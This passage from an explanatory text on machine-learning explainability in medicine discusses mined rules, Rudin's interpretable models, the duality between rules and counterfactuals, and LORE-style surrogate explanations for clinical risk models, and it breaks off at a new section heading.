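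*Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits* (Luo, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) deliberately uses mined rules alongside a predictive model. A gradient-boosting model predicts which patients with asthma will need emergency or inpatient care in the next year. A second model, a collection of rules, links patterns in past records to the outcomes that followed, and the program shows the rules that fit the patient. One rule applies to patients with at least 12 emergency visits and at least 21 different asthma drugs in the past year. Each rule in the collection had to be right for at least half of the patients who met its conditions. A clinician removes conditions that could not plausibly raise the risk and attaches suggested interventions to the rest.

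The method found at least one rule for 391 of the 436 patients (89.7%) whose hospital visits the first model had correctly predicted. Zeng, Arjomandi and Luo (2022) applied the same method to COPD in *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Predictions on Severe Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Exacerbations* and found a rule for 100 of 103 such patients (97.1%). A prediction counts as explained if the patient fits a rule with the same outcome, whether or not the first model relied on anything in that rule, so these percentages do not measure fidelity. They also cover only correct predictions, which excludes the 649 patients whom the COPD model flagged but who had no severe exacerbation.

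In the COPD study, 134 of the 182 patients who had a severe exacerbation (73.6%) fitted a rule. The model identified 103 of the 182, and 100 of those fitted a rule. The other 34 patients who fitted a rule were therefore among the 79 that the model missed. The rules pointed to an exacerbation in these 34 patients but the model predicted none, so the rules cannot explain its predictions for them.

Mined rules can still be useful, because a care manager choosing an intervention may care more about the patient's outcome than about the model. But there are too many to read. The COPD collection has 460,592 rules, and the typical correctly flagged patient fitted 4,474 of them. The program therefore has to rank them, and Zeng and colleagues print the top three for each of three patients. The top rule for one patient includes being Black or African American. Exacerbations were frequent among patients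 with that combination of features, but we can't tell from the rule whether race raised this patient's score in the first model.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Developers could avoid such gaps between a model and the rules that explain it by using only models that people can read. The best-known argument for doing so is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also worked on the stroke list.

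Rudin argues that any explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. The user also cannot tell which explanations are wrong. This is a strong objection to a surrogate for the whole model, but a weaker one to an explanation for a single patient, which doesn't have to match the model everywhere. A developer can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered data. Rudin also objects to counterfactuals because the easiest change differs from person to person, and developers rarely know how hard each change would be for someone.

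Rudin also argues that, for tabular data whose columns mean something to people, interpretable models need not be less accurate. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved accuracy much more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data. In criminal justice, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs.

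Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Limited data usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, and these models form what is called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. Rudin presents this as a likely explanation, not a proof, so developers have to test it on each new problem. For stroke, the readable list came within 0.02 AUC of the random forest, which supports the claim. Even a small gap can matter, though, if it changes who gets treatment. All of Rudin's accuracy comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, and methods for tabular data have changed since then.

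The claim is harder to defend for images, text and time series. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that almost no rule-based system suits text or images, because there are too many features. A rule about the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. Rudin accepts that short rules do not suit pixels and proposes another kind of readable model, a neural network that compares parts of an image with typical parts of training images. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. But the network still learns what counts as similar, so a doctor could see which patches it matched but not why. To get short rules from a time series such as hourly heart rates, a developer first has to reduce the readings to a few numbers, such as the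 highest value in a day, and may lose the pattern that mattered.

Readable rules can also contain features that are hard to interpret. One of the COPD rules requires an average inpatient stay between 0.61 and 7.66 days in the past year. Anyone can check whether a patient meets this condition, but few could explain the limits or say what they imply for care. Rudin's claim applies only to meaningful features, so someone has to check that the features are meaningful.

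Rudin answers the objection that a rule model may have hundreds of rules by pointing out that, in a rule set, any one satisfied rule is a complete reason for a high-risk output, so the screen needs to show only that rule. This does not work for low-risk outputs, which require every rule to fail. If there are two rules, "lactate below 4 and respiratory rate below 25" is enough to show that both fail, but with 300 rules the explanation would need to include enough of the patient's findings to show that all 300 fail.

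Interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but Rudin considers this extra effort small compared with the harm that a flawed model can do in medicine or criminal justice. Interpretable models are also easier to combine with facts from outside the data. A doctor can see that the stroke list above leaves out high blood pressure, which CHADS₂ includes, and can take the patient's blood pressure into account.

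Rudin concludes that for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators could ban opaque models where an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well interpretable ones perform on the same task. Neither proposal excludes an opaque model that is clearly more accurate, so the argument against using one for a ward alarm depends on someone comparing its accuracy with that of interpretable models.

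When many models are equally good, a small change in the training data can produce a completely different decision tree. Rudin sees having many models as an advantage, because experts can choose the tree that makes the most sense to them. But the reasons for a patient's risk may differ between two equally accurate trees.

### Reorganising rules about radiotherapy risk

Rules can be hard to use even when each one is readable. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (September 2026), Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues worked on a system that predicts arm lymphedema, a lasting swelling that can follow radiotherapy for breast cancer. The data covered 4,177 patients, of whom 259 (6.2%) developed it. The original predictor was a group of 30 neural networks, with an AUC of 0.832 against 0.824 for a random forest. Both models are opaque, so the comparison does not show how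 much accuracy a readable model would lose. An extraction program then produced 207 rules, averaging 3.5 conditions each, to represent the networks' decisions.

A patient may satisfy several of these rules, and the rules refer to 79 technical inputs. Umbrico and colleagues grouped the inputs into 29 clinical factors, such as body mass index and type of surgery. They scored each factor with a formula adapted from document search. A factor scores highly if it makes up a large part of a rule that covers many patients and if it appears in many of the rules that the patient satisfies.

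They tested 29 people, whom they had recruited by convenience. The group included AI experts and people without that expertise, but Umbrico and colleagues do not report how many were clinicians. Each participant rated three displays for four patient profiles on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Display | Ease of interpretation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Radar chart of factors | 3.45 | 3.33 |
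| List of factors with percentages | 3.85 | 3.82 |

These are opinions, and the study did not test whether participants understood the prediction better. The displays also differed in grouping, scoring and layout at once, so the results don't show which of these helped.

The reorganised display was also slightly less faithful. When the team replaced a patient's highest-scoring inputs with values from other patients, the predicted class changed in 24.4% of trials. It changed in 27.8% when inputs were ranked by how often they appeared in the patient's rules, and in 3.9% when they were ordered at random. More fundamentally, a list of factors with percentages is an attribution, so it no longer shows which conditions were enough for the output, which was the reason for using rules.

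### Exact counterfactuals

Rule models have another advantage, which is that a computer can find their counterfactuals exactly. The gradual search that Wachter and colleagues devised would get nowhere on a rule model, because the output stays the same until a value crosses a threshold. But the thresholds are written in the model, so no such search is necessary. For the ward model:

low risk = (lactate < 4 and respiratory rate < 25) or (lactate < 4 and systolic pressure ≥ 100)

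Each bracket defines a box-shaped region of inputs. To find the nearest point in a box, the computer keeps every value already within the limits and moves each of the others just inside. For the invented patient, the two boxes give the two counterfactuals from the previous section. Every low-risk patient is in at least one of these boxes, so no counterfactual can be closer than the nearer of the two.

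The stroke list is short enough to find a counterfactual by hand. A 75-year-old whose only relevant history is a mini-stroke has a predicted risk of 23.8%. If the target is below 10%, only the last two rows of the table qualify, and the nearest change is to remove the mini-stroke, which gives 8.7%. Nobody can undo a mini-stroke, but the result confirms that it alone accounts for the higher prediction. If the patient also had a narrowed carotid artery, removing the mini-stroke would lower the predicted risk only to 15.8%, so the counterfactual would have to change both.

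An exact method can also prove that no counterfactual exists, for example when the developer holds both the respiratory rate and the blood pressure of the invented patient constant. A failed search does not prove this, so when DiCE found no counterfactual for 38% of the high-risk patients in the diabetes study, some may still have existed.

The work depends on the number of boxes. A decision tree with 50 leaves has 50 boxes, which a computer can check almost instantly. A rule list can have many more, because each rule applies only where the earlier ones fail, and a rule with two conditions can fail in two ways. Ten such rules can divide the remaining inputs into as many as 1,024 overlapping boxes. In a model that adds up hundreds of trees, each box is a combination of one leaf from every tree, and there may be too many to list.

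The result is exact only for the rules themselves. If they approximate a neural network, as the 207 lymphedema rules do, the network may still classify a patient just outside a rule's limits as high risk, and the developer has to run the network to find out. Mined rules are an even weaker guide to the model's predictions. An asthma patient with 11 emergency visits instead of 12 would no longer fit the rule about emergency visits and drugs, but the model that makes the predictions does not use that rule and might still flag the patient.

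## What a rule and a counterfactual tell together that neither tells alone

An exact rule explanation is a claim about every input that meets its conditions, so a single counterexample refutes it, even if the rule holds for every patient in the hospital's records. A counterfactual explanation is a claim about only one input. One example can establish it, but doesn't show what the model does on any other input.

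Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, illustrate the difference with life insurance. A model turns Bob down, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would have accepted him if he didn't smoke. Bob then learns that his friend Charlie smokes and was accepted. Charlie may differ from Bob in other ways, but Bob cannot tell that from the counterfactual. A rule explanation might be that the model turns down everyone who smokes and has a blood pressure of at least 140. Bob can then see that Charlie could have been accepted because his blood pressure is lower. But from the rule alone, Bob cannot tell whether giving up smoking would help, because the model might also turn down non-smokers with high blood pressure.

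The rule reassures Bob only if it is globally consistent, meaning that the model gives the same output for every possible input that satisfies the rule. In the invented ward model, "lactate is at least 4" is globally consistent, but the anchor from the previous section, "lactate is at least 3.8", is not.

### Why no counterfactual fits an exact rule

Geng and colleagues prove that if a model's globally consistent rule is true of a patient, it is false of every counterfactual for that patient.

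1. Suppose that x′ satisfies R.
2. Every input that satisfies R gets the same output as x, so f(x′) = f(x).
3. But x′ is a counterfactual, so f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so x′ cannot satisfy R.

For the invented patient (lactate 4.5, respiratory rate 28, systolic pressure 95), "lactate is at least 4" is an exact rule, so every counterfactual, however distant, must have a lactate below 4. "Respiratory rate is at least 25 and pressure is below 100" is also exact, so every counterfactual must also have a respiratory rate below 25 or a pressure of at least 100. The two counterfactuals from the earlier sections, lactate 3.9 with respiratory rate 24 and lactate 3.9 with pressure 100, meet both conditions.

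The model makes the same prediction for every patient who meets all the conditions of a globally consistent rule. A counterfactual changes that prediction, so it must break at least one condition of every globally consistent rule for the original prediction. Geng and colleagues call this the duality theorem. Developers can use it to check explanations against each other. Suppose a screen explained a high-risk prediction with the rule "lactate is at least 4" and showed a counterfactual that changed only the breathing and the blood pressure. At least one of the two would be wrong, because the counterfactual leaves lactate unchanged. The developer could run the model on the altered patient, and if the output were low risk, the rule would be false.

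### From rules to changes and back

Two years earlier, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, had proved a stronger result about which findings appear in rules and counterfactuals. It needs two definitions:

- A minimal sufficient set is a set of the patient's findings that fixes the output, whatever happens to the other findings, and that would no longer do so if any member were left out. Each one corresponds to a minimal rule.
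- A minimal change set is a set of findings that can change the output if they take suitable new values while everything else stays the same, and no smaller part of the set can do this.

Ignatiev and colleagues showed that the minimal sufficient sets determine the minimal change sets, and vice versa. A set "hits" a family of sets if it shares at least one member with every set in the family. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the sets that hit the family of minimal change sets and would no longer do so if any member were removed. The same holds with the two families swapped. They took the mathematics from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty devices.

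If a set of findings shares no member with some change set, altering the findings in that change set can change the output while every finding in the first set keeps its value, so the first set is not sufficient. If a set shares a member with every change set, the findings outside it contain no change set. Altering them therefore cannot change the output, and the set is sufficient.

For the invented patient, the minimal sufficient sets are {lactate} and {respiratory rate, pressure}. Each minimal change set for this patient contains one finding from each of them, which gives {lactate, respiratory rate} and {lactate, pressure}.

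We can recover the two rules from those change sets by finding the sets that share a member with both and have no superfluous members. Lactate is in both, so {lactate} is enough. Without lactate, respiratory rate is needed for one and pressure for the other, which gives {respiratory rate, pressure}. The set {lactate, respiratory rate} also shares a member with both, but respiratory rate is superfluous there.

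The same step in algebra is the distributive law. With L for the high lactate, R for the fast breathing and P for the low pressure:

L or (R and P) = (L or R) and (L or P)

The left side lists the combinations of findings that keep the output at high risk. Each bracket on the right contains two findings, and at least one of them must remain for the output to stay the same.

Minimal sufficient sets are also called "abductive explanations", "prime implicant explanations" and "sufficient reasons", and change sets are also called "contrastive explanations" and "necessary reasons", as *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes. The terms are not used consistently, though, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "sufficient reason" for a set of values that would lead to a different decision, which is almost the opposite of the meaning above.

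### A reason that the rule list does not report

The obvious explanation for the invented patient's alarm is the rule the computer applied, "lactate is at least 4". The computer stopped checking once that rule matched, so its record doesn't show that the patient's breathing and blood pressure would have been enough to trigger the alarm by themselves. A clinician could reasonably expect the alarm to clear once the lactate fell.

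The counterfactual "lactate 3.9 and respiratory rate 24" shows that this expectation is wrong. Both changes are necessary, so lowering the lactate alone must leave the output at high risk, which means there must be a second rule that does not involve lactate. More generally, a minimal change set with three findings means that the patient satisfies at least three minimal rules, because changing each finding must break a rule that changing the other two leaves intact.

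Another invented patient is less sick, with the same lactate of 4.5 but a respiratory rate of 16 and a pressure of 120. The computer applies the same rule to both patients, so a screen showing only that rule would look identical. The counterfactuals differ, because for the less sick patient, lowering lactate to 3.9 is enough to change the computer's output.

*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives an abstract example with the same structure as the ward model. It also describes the opposite fault, where the rule that applied has four conditions but two of them are enough for the output. The rule that applied can therefore be either incomplete or too long as an explanation.

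Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained rule lists on 72 public datasets and computed every minimal rule and change set for every record. Most records had only one minimal rule, so the problem of a second reason does not arise for them. But in some datasets the average was as high as 22.7 rules per record. Patients with several abnormalities at once are the most likely to satisfy several rules, and on a ward they are often the sickest.

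### A complete account of one decision

The list of all minimal rules for a decision is a complete account of it, and is equivalent to the list of all its minimal change sets. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines the "complete reason" for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the invented patient it is "lactate at least 4, or respiratory rate at least 25 and pressure below 100". For the less sick patient it is just "lactate at least 4".

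They use this to decide when "because" is justified. By their definition, a model made a decision "because of X" only if X is the sole sufficient reason. "High risk because the lactate is at least 4" is therefore correct for the less sick patient but not for the invented one. For the invented patient, a screen could correctly display "still high risk even if the lactate were below 4, because the respiratory rate is at least 25 and the pressure is below 100".

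One rule and one counterfactual usually don't explain an output completely. Suppose the screen shows "lactate is at least 4" and "low risk if lactate were 3.9 and respiratory rate 24". A clinician can work out that a second rule exists and that it involves respiratory rate, but not that blood pressure matters. The clinician can tell that the pair is complete when both parts name the same single finding, as they do for the less sick patient. That finding is then enough for the output, and any other rule must also include it.

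With realistic models the gap is often much wider. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees, the same general type of model as eCARTv5, on six public datasets and listed every explanation for each record:

| Data | Minimal rules per person | Minimal change sets per person |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applications (Lending) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Income (Adult) | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Credit risk (German) | 59.2 | 66.8 |

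Nobody on a ward would read 59 rules, so a complete list of rules is often more useful for auditing a model than for treating a patient. A screen could at least show how many other rules the patient satisfies.

A list of change sets also leaves out the new values, which a counterfactual supplies. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) describes a model that rejects a college applicant with medium grades and a failed essay. Grades and essay together form a change set. The model would accept the applicant with high grades and a passed essay, but would still reject them with low grades and a passed essay. Similarly, for the change set {lactate, respiratory rate}, a clinician needs to know that the respiratory rate has to fall, since a rise from 28 to 40 would not change the prediction.

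Even with the values added, a complete account describes only the function that turns inputs into outputs. It leaves out accuracy, uncertainty and the origin of the data. The account is the same whether developers tested the ward model on a million admissions or never tested it, whether the lactate is a borderline 4.1 or a 12, and whether or not the blood sample was spoiled.

### Testing a rule by searching for a counterfactual

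Developers can also use duality to find rules for an opaque model. A rule is globally consistent if no counterfactual satisfies it. A program can therefore test a rule by keeping its conditions fixed and varying everything else in search of a counterfactual. If it finds one, the altered patient shows what the rule lacks.

This example applies Geng and colleagues' method to the invented patient and assumes that the ward model is opaque. The method uses the patient's own values as the limits in each condition.

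1. Start with a candidate, such as "respiratory rate at least 28".
2. Search for a counterfactual that satisfies it. The search finds lactate 3.9 and pressure 100 with the respiratory rate still at 28, so the candidate is not globally consistent.
3. By the duality theorem, every exact rule must contain a condition that this altered patient breaks. The options are "lactate at least 4.5" and "pressure at most 95". Adding each one to the candidate gives two longer rules.
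4. Search again for each. Neither search finds a counterfactual, so the program accepts both rules.
5. Remove any condition that isn't needed. In the rule with lactate, the respiratory rate can go, which leaves "lactate at least 4.5".

The result is narrower than the model's real rule, which starts at 4. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A counterfactual search tries to directly find one combination of feature values that breaks a rule. Checking the rule by brute force would take far longer. In one dataset, a typical rule involves 10 of the 34 features, so a full check would have to test every combination of values for the other 24.

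Geng and colleagues compared their algorithms with Anchors and with MinSetCover, a method by Rudin and Yaron Shaposhnik that looks for the shortest rule with no exceptions in a database. In one test, a decision tree used census records from the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For 10,000 people, 97.4% of MinSetCover's rules and about 87% of Anchors' rules were not globally consistent. The two algorithms that used counterfactuals produced only globally consistent rules.

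These figures count a rule as a failure if it has any exceptions, even if it holds for 96% of inputs, so they do not mean that the rules were usually wrong. Anchors is designed to find rules with high but not necessarily perfect precision, and MinSetCover guarantees only that its rules have no exceptions among the recorded cases. Still, a reader who takes either kind of rule to mean "everyone with these findings gets this output" would usually be mistaken.

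The comparison also favours the new algorithms in one respect, because Geng and colleagues judged every rule with the counterfactual program GeCo, which two of those algorithms had already used to build and check their rules. GeCo fails a rule only when it finds an actual counterexample, so a failure is solid evidence, but a rule may pass only because GeCo missed one. On two datasets with neural networks, GeCo was less reliable, and between 1% and 23% of the rules from the two algorithms that use it failed.

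Geng and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment. They built artificial models that each consisted of one known rule, 1,000 at each of several sizes, and checked whether the methods recovered the rule. The two algorithms with counterfactual search found exactly the right rule every time. For models with six conditions, only 7.8% of the rules from Anchors and 1.3% of those from MinSetCover were consistent. Real models are messier, but this is good evidence that counterfactuals improve the search.

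### Impossible patients

Global consistency covers every combination of values, including ones that no patient could have. Arguably, a rule should not fail because of a patient who cannot exist. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives "men cannot be pregnant" as an example of a fact that such definitions ignore. Some of the counterexamples in the Adult test may also have been impossible people, such as husbands recorded as unmarried.

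The usual response is to restrict the domain to inputs that satisfy a list of known facts. A rule then has to hold only for those inputs, and a counterfactual has to be one of them. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, proved that the duality between rules and change sets still holds under this restriction. Minimal rules can become shorter, because a rule that includes "husband" no longer needs "married". Change sets can become longer, because changing one value may require changing another so that the input still describes a possible person. For boosted trees on the Adult data, the shortest rule for each person fell from 5.02 features to 2.84 on average, while the smallest change set grew from 1.10 to 2.13. Yu and colleagues also argue that methods such as Anchors may look considerably more accurate when impossible inputs are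 excluded from the evaluation.

Restricting the domain with background facts can, however, make a rule harder to interpret. Suppose a model flags every woman for an iron test, using only the sex field, and the patient is a pregnant woman. If the domain includes pregnant men, the only minimal rule is "female", and changing the patient's sex is enough to change the output. Once the domain excludes them, a counterfactual has to change both sex and pregnancy. By duality, "pregnant" is then also a minimal rule, since every pregnant patient in the domain is a woman. This rule is true of the patients the model flags, but the model never uses the pregnancy field. Yu and colleagues partly address this problem with a procedure that lists the background facts on which a rule depends, so that users can examine them.

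Somebody also has to supply the facts, a task that *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls a major difficulty. Yu and colleagues extracted theirs automatically, as if-then patterns that had no exceptions in the training data. On average, these patterns were more than 99% accurate on held-out test data. In medicine, the remaining exceptions could be patients with rare conditions. A program that treated such patients as impossible could display a rule that does not hold for them.

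Another way to soften the definition is to require only that the output stay the same with high probability, as Anchors does. Impossible patients then carry little or no weight, provided the probabilities are realistic. But adding a condition can make a rule less likely to be right, so a program can no longer find a minimal rule just by removing conditions one at a time. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the task becomes NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

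### The cost of exact explanations

To prove that a rule has no exceptions, a program needs access to the model's internal structure, which it translates into logical or arithmetic constraints. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the basic procedure for neural networks. The program starts with all the patient's values fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a solver (a program that searches for a solution to the constraints or proves that none exists) checks whether the output could now change. If it could, the program fixes that value again.

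For the invented patient, a program that released lactate first would give the clinician a rule about respiratory rate and pressure, while one that released respiratory rate first would give a rule about lactate alone. Both rules are exact and minimal, so the developer's choice of order determines which one the clinician sees, much as the choice of distance measure determines which counterfactual appears.

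The computation needed depends heavily on the type of model. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can quickly list every change set for a decision tree. Darwiche and Ji prove that the number of change sets never exceeds the number of leaves with a different output. The ward model written as a tree has two low-risk leaves, and the invented patient has two change sets. Finding the shortest rule is NP-hard even for a tree.

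Finding even one minimal rule for a rule list is NP-hard, although people consider these models easy to read. The difficulty arises because whether a later rule applies depends on every rule above it. In practice, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva could still find all explanations for all records on a laptop within half an hour per list, although some lists had more than 2,000 rules. For the boosted trees in the table above, finding all explanations took Ignatiev and colleagues an average of 1.4 seconds per person on the income data and 16.9 seconds on the German credit data. Those models had 50 shallow trees per class, and larger ones could take much longer.

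The shortest rule is hardest to find for neural networks. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that even getting reasonably close to the shortest rule is NP-hard or worse. Recent methods therefore produce rules that are provably sufficient but not necessarily the shortest. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first explains a smaller, simplified network, which is built so that any set of inputs sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

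*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the worst-case effect of each input on the output, which lets it release many inputs at once. For a network that recognises traffic signs, this took 7.4 seconds per image, compared with 185 seconds for the best earlier method, and the explanations were slightly smaller. The paper also reports the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

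The traffic-sign explanations still contained 322 pixels on average, and the guarantee covers only images in which each pixel changes very slightly. A similar guarantee would be of little use on the ward. If none of the invented patient's values could move by more than 0.1, the lactate would stay above 4 and the output would be high risk whatever else changed, so the minimal rule would have no conditions. To make the rule useful to a clinician, the proof has to cover the whole range of values that patients have, and exact methods for large networks are slowest over that range.

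## Extracting rules and counterfactuals from an opaque model

When exact methods are too slow, or a developer cannot see inside the model, a simpler option is to run the model on made-up patients and record the outputs. Several methods use those outputs to train a local surrogate, usually a small decision tree, and extract both the rule and the counterfactuals from it. The two never contradict each other because they come from the same tree, but either can fail to match the model's behavior.

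### How LORE works

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced the method LORE, which later medical versions adapt. Suppose that a developer cannot see inside the ward model and wants to explain its output for the invented patient, who has a lactate of 4.5, a respiratory rate of 28 and a systolic pressure of 95. LORE has five steps:

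1. Create artificial neighbours of the patient. A genetic algorithm starts with 500 copies of the patient, replaces some values at random with values that occur in the data, and swaps values between copies. It keeps the altered patients with the best scores and repeats the process ten times. One such search looks for neighbours with the same output as the patient and another for neighbours with the opposite output, which gives about 1,000 in all.
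2. Label each neighbour with the opaque model's output.
3. Train a decision tree to predict these labels.
4. Follow the real patient's path through the tree. The conditions along it form the rule.
5. Find every path that ends in the other output, count the conditions that the patient does not meet, and keep the paths with the fewest. These are the counterfactual rules.

In the first search, the score for a neighbour z of the patient x is

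score(z) = S + (1 − d(x, z)) − C

where S is 1 if the model gives z the same output as x, C is 1 if z is an exact copy of x, and both are otherwise 0. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. An altered patient at a distance of 0.1 scores 1.9 if the model calls it high-risk and 0.9 if not. An exact copy scores only 1, so the search moves away from the copies it started with. In the second search, S is 1 if the outputs differ.

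If the tree reproduced the ward model exactly, the patient's path would end after the first question and the rule would be "lactate is at least 4". Both paths to low risk require a lactate below 4. One also requires a respiratory rate below 25, and the other requires a respiratory rate of at least 25 and a pressure of at least 100. The patient fails two conditions on each path, so LORE would return both paths, which match the two counterfactuals that an exact method finds.

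LORE counts unmet conditions instead of measuring distance, so it treats a fall in lactate from 12 to 3.9 the same as a fall from 4.1 to 3.9. A counterfactual rule covers a whole region of inputs, which makes it more informative than a single altered patient but also easier to get wrong. LORE can turn the rule into a single example by moving each unmet value just past its threshold.

LORE's tree is small because it only has to imitate the model near one person. Guidotti and colleagues trained a single tree to imitate the model for everyone in a set of census records. That tree was 12 levels deep, compared with an average of about four for LORE's trees, and it agreed with the model less often.

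### Counterfactuals that change only the tree's output

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about income, reoffending and credit, with three kinds of opaque model. On the artificial neighbours, the tree's agreement with the model was 0.993, where 1 is complete agreement. The two agreed for 96.2% of the real people whose outputs were being explained, but for only 58.8% of the counterfactual examples. In the other 41%, the suggested change altered the tree's output but not the model's. With four other ways of choosing neighbours, agreement on these examples was lower still, between 34.9% and 50.1%.

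The ward model can show how a tree with such high fidelity produces so many false counterfactuals. Suppose that 480 of the 500 high-risk neighbours have a lactate of at least 4, and the other 20 have a lower lactate but fast breathing and low blood pressure. All 500 low-risk neighbours have a lactate below 4. A tree with a single question, whether lactate is at least 4, then agrees with the model on 980 of the 1,000 neighbours, and training might well stop there. The explanation would be:

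- Rule: high risk because lactate is at least 4.
- Counterfactual rule: low risk if lactate is below 4.

The rule is correct, but if this patient's lactate were 3.9, the model would still predict high risk because of the patient's breathing and blood pressure. The 20 neighbours that the tree gets wrong are those that would most resemble this patient with a lactate of 3.9.

The duality theorem allows us to compare the rule with the counterfactual, but doing so would not reveal the mistake, because a lactate of 3.9 does break the rule on the screen. This lactate value does not break the rule about breathing and pressure, but the tree does not contain that rule.

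Counterfactual examples are especially vulnerable to differences between the tree and the model because they lie just past a threshold. If the tree puts the lactate threshold at 4.1 and the model puts it at 4, lowering a patient's lactate to 4.05 changes only the tree's output. High average fidelity gives little protection against such errors, and Guidotti and colleagues calculated fidelity on the same neighbours they had used to train the tree.

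### What the 2022 version adds

LORE creates its neighbours at random, so two runs for the same person can give different explanations. Over ten runs, the sets of features in LORE's rules overlapped by 69% to 87% on average, depending on the data and the model. For Anchors, the overlap was 32% to 79%.

*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) makes the method more stable by generating five sets of neighbours, training a tree on each and merging the five trees into one. This reduces the influence of chance variation in any one set. Users can enter constraints, such as "sex cannot change" or "age cannot fall", and the program discards any counterfactual rule that violates them. Finally, the program runs the original model on each counterfactual example and withholds the example if the output does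 not change.

These are the averages over all the datasets and models in the test:

| Measure | 2018 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs for the same person | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Variation between similar people | 0.123 | 0.073 |
| Conditions in the rule | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Neighbours that satisfy the rule | 49% | 74% |
| Precision of the rule | 99% | 77% |

The explanations are more stable, and the rules are shorter and cover more people, but precision falls sharply. The model gives a different output for nearly a quarter of the neighbours that satisfy the new rule. A clinician who assumed that satisfying the rule guarantees the model's output would often be wrong.

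Guidotti and colleagues also tested a variant that uses the five trees to relabel the neighbours and then trains one final tree on all the neighbours, instead of merging the five. Its rules had a precision of 99.8%, and its explanations were almost as stable as those from the merged tree. The rules were longer, at 5.1 conditions, and covered only 48.5% of neighbours. This variant looks like the better choice for medicine, where a false rule may do more harm than a narrow one.

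The constraints made counterfactuals more usable, but each one required more changes and each person got fewer alternatives. The average number of conditions changed rose from 1.2 or 1.3, depending on the type of model, to between 2.2 and 2.5. An explanation took more than five minutes on average, which would be too slow for a ward alarm. Guidotti and colleagues had not tried to make the program fast and suggest running parts of it in parallel.

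### Explaining a program that predicts diabetic eye disease

Researchers in Spain have adapted LORE to RETIPROGRAM, which the Hospital Sant Joan in Reus uses to estimate the risk of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The program combines 100 fuzzy decision trees and uses nine inputs, including age, years since the diabetes diagnosis, type of treatment and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. In a fuzzy tree, a value can belong partly to two ranges. An HbA1c of 9, for example, belongs to "8 to 9" with a weight of 0.2 and to "more than 9" with a weight of 0.8. The developers trained the program on 1,212 patient records, and it was 80% accurate when tested on another 1,111.

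*A Comparative Study of Two Rule-Based Explanation Methods* (2022) examines C-LORE-F, a version of LORE for this program. It uses a systematic search instead of a genetic algorithm, moving one value at a time into the next range up or down. It never changes a patient's sex or lowers their age. The search produces 800 neighbours, and a complete explanation takes about nine seconds, which the study describes as acceptable during a consultation.

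The study generated three counterfactual examples for one high-risk patient. The first lowered HbA1c to 6.5, and the other two changed only the type of treatment. According to the study, changing the treatment would decrease the risk of retinopathy. This is the same mistake as reading a lower oxygen setting as advice, because doctors choose a diabetes treatment partly by how advanced the disease is. The study found the counterfactual examples "not sufficiently good", mainly because the tree's outputs matched RETIPROGRAM's less often on them than on other cases.

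In *Fuzzy-LORE*, Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues (2022) tried to correct this weakness in two ways. They replaced the ordinary surrogate tree with a fuzzy one that uses the same ranges as RETIPROGRAM. They also moved each changed value to the middle of its new range instead of just past the edge. For example, a patient whose HbA1c needs to fall from 9 to between 6 and 7 gets a target of 6.5.

They compared four methods on the 1,111 test patients, including Guided-LORE, the group's first version with a systematic search:

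| Method | Agreement on the patients themselves | Agreement on their counterfactual examples |
|---|---|---|
| LORE | 95% | 79% |
| Guided-LORE | 99% | 83% |
| C-LORE-F | 100% | 89% |
| Fuzzy-LORE | 100% | 96% |

As in the 2018 tests, agreement on the patients themselves was high for every method, but it was little help in judging the counterfactuals. Some of the improvement probably comes from moving values to the middle of a range, since a value well inside a low-risk region still counts as low-risk if the surrogate has misplaced the boundary slightly. The disadvantage is that the patient sees a larger change than the model requires.

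Maaroof and colleagues report that the alternatives for a patient were still too similar. Their figures measure agreement with RETIPROGRAM, which is wrong about one patient in five. They do not show whether reaching the targets would protect patients' sight.

### Using real records instead of artificial ones

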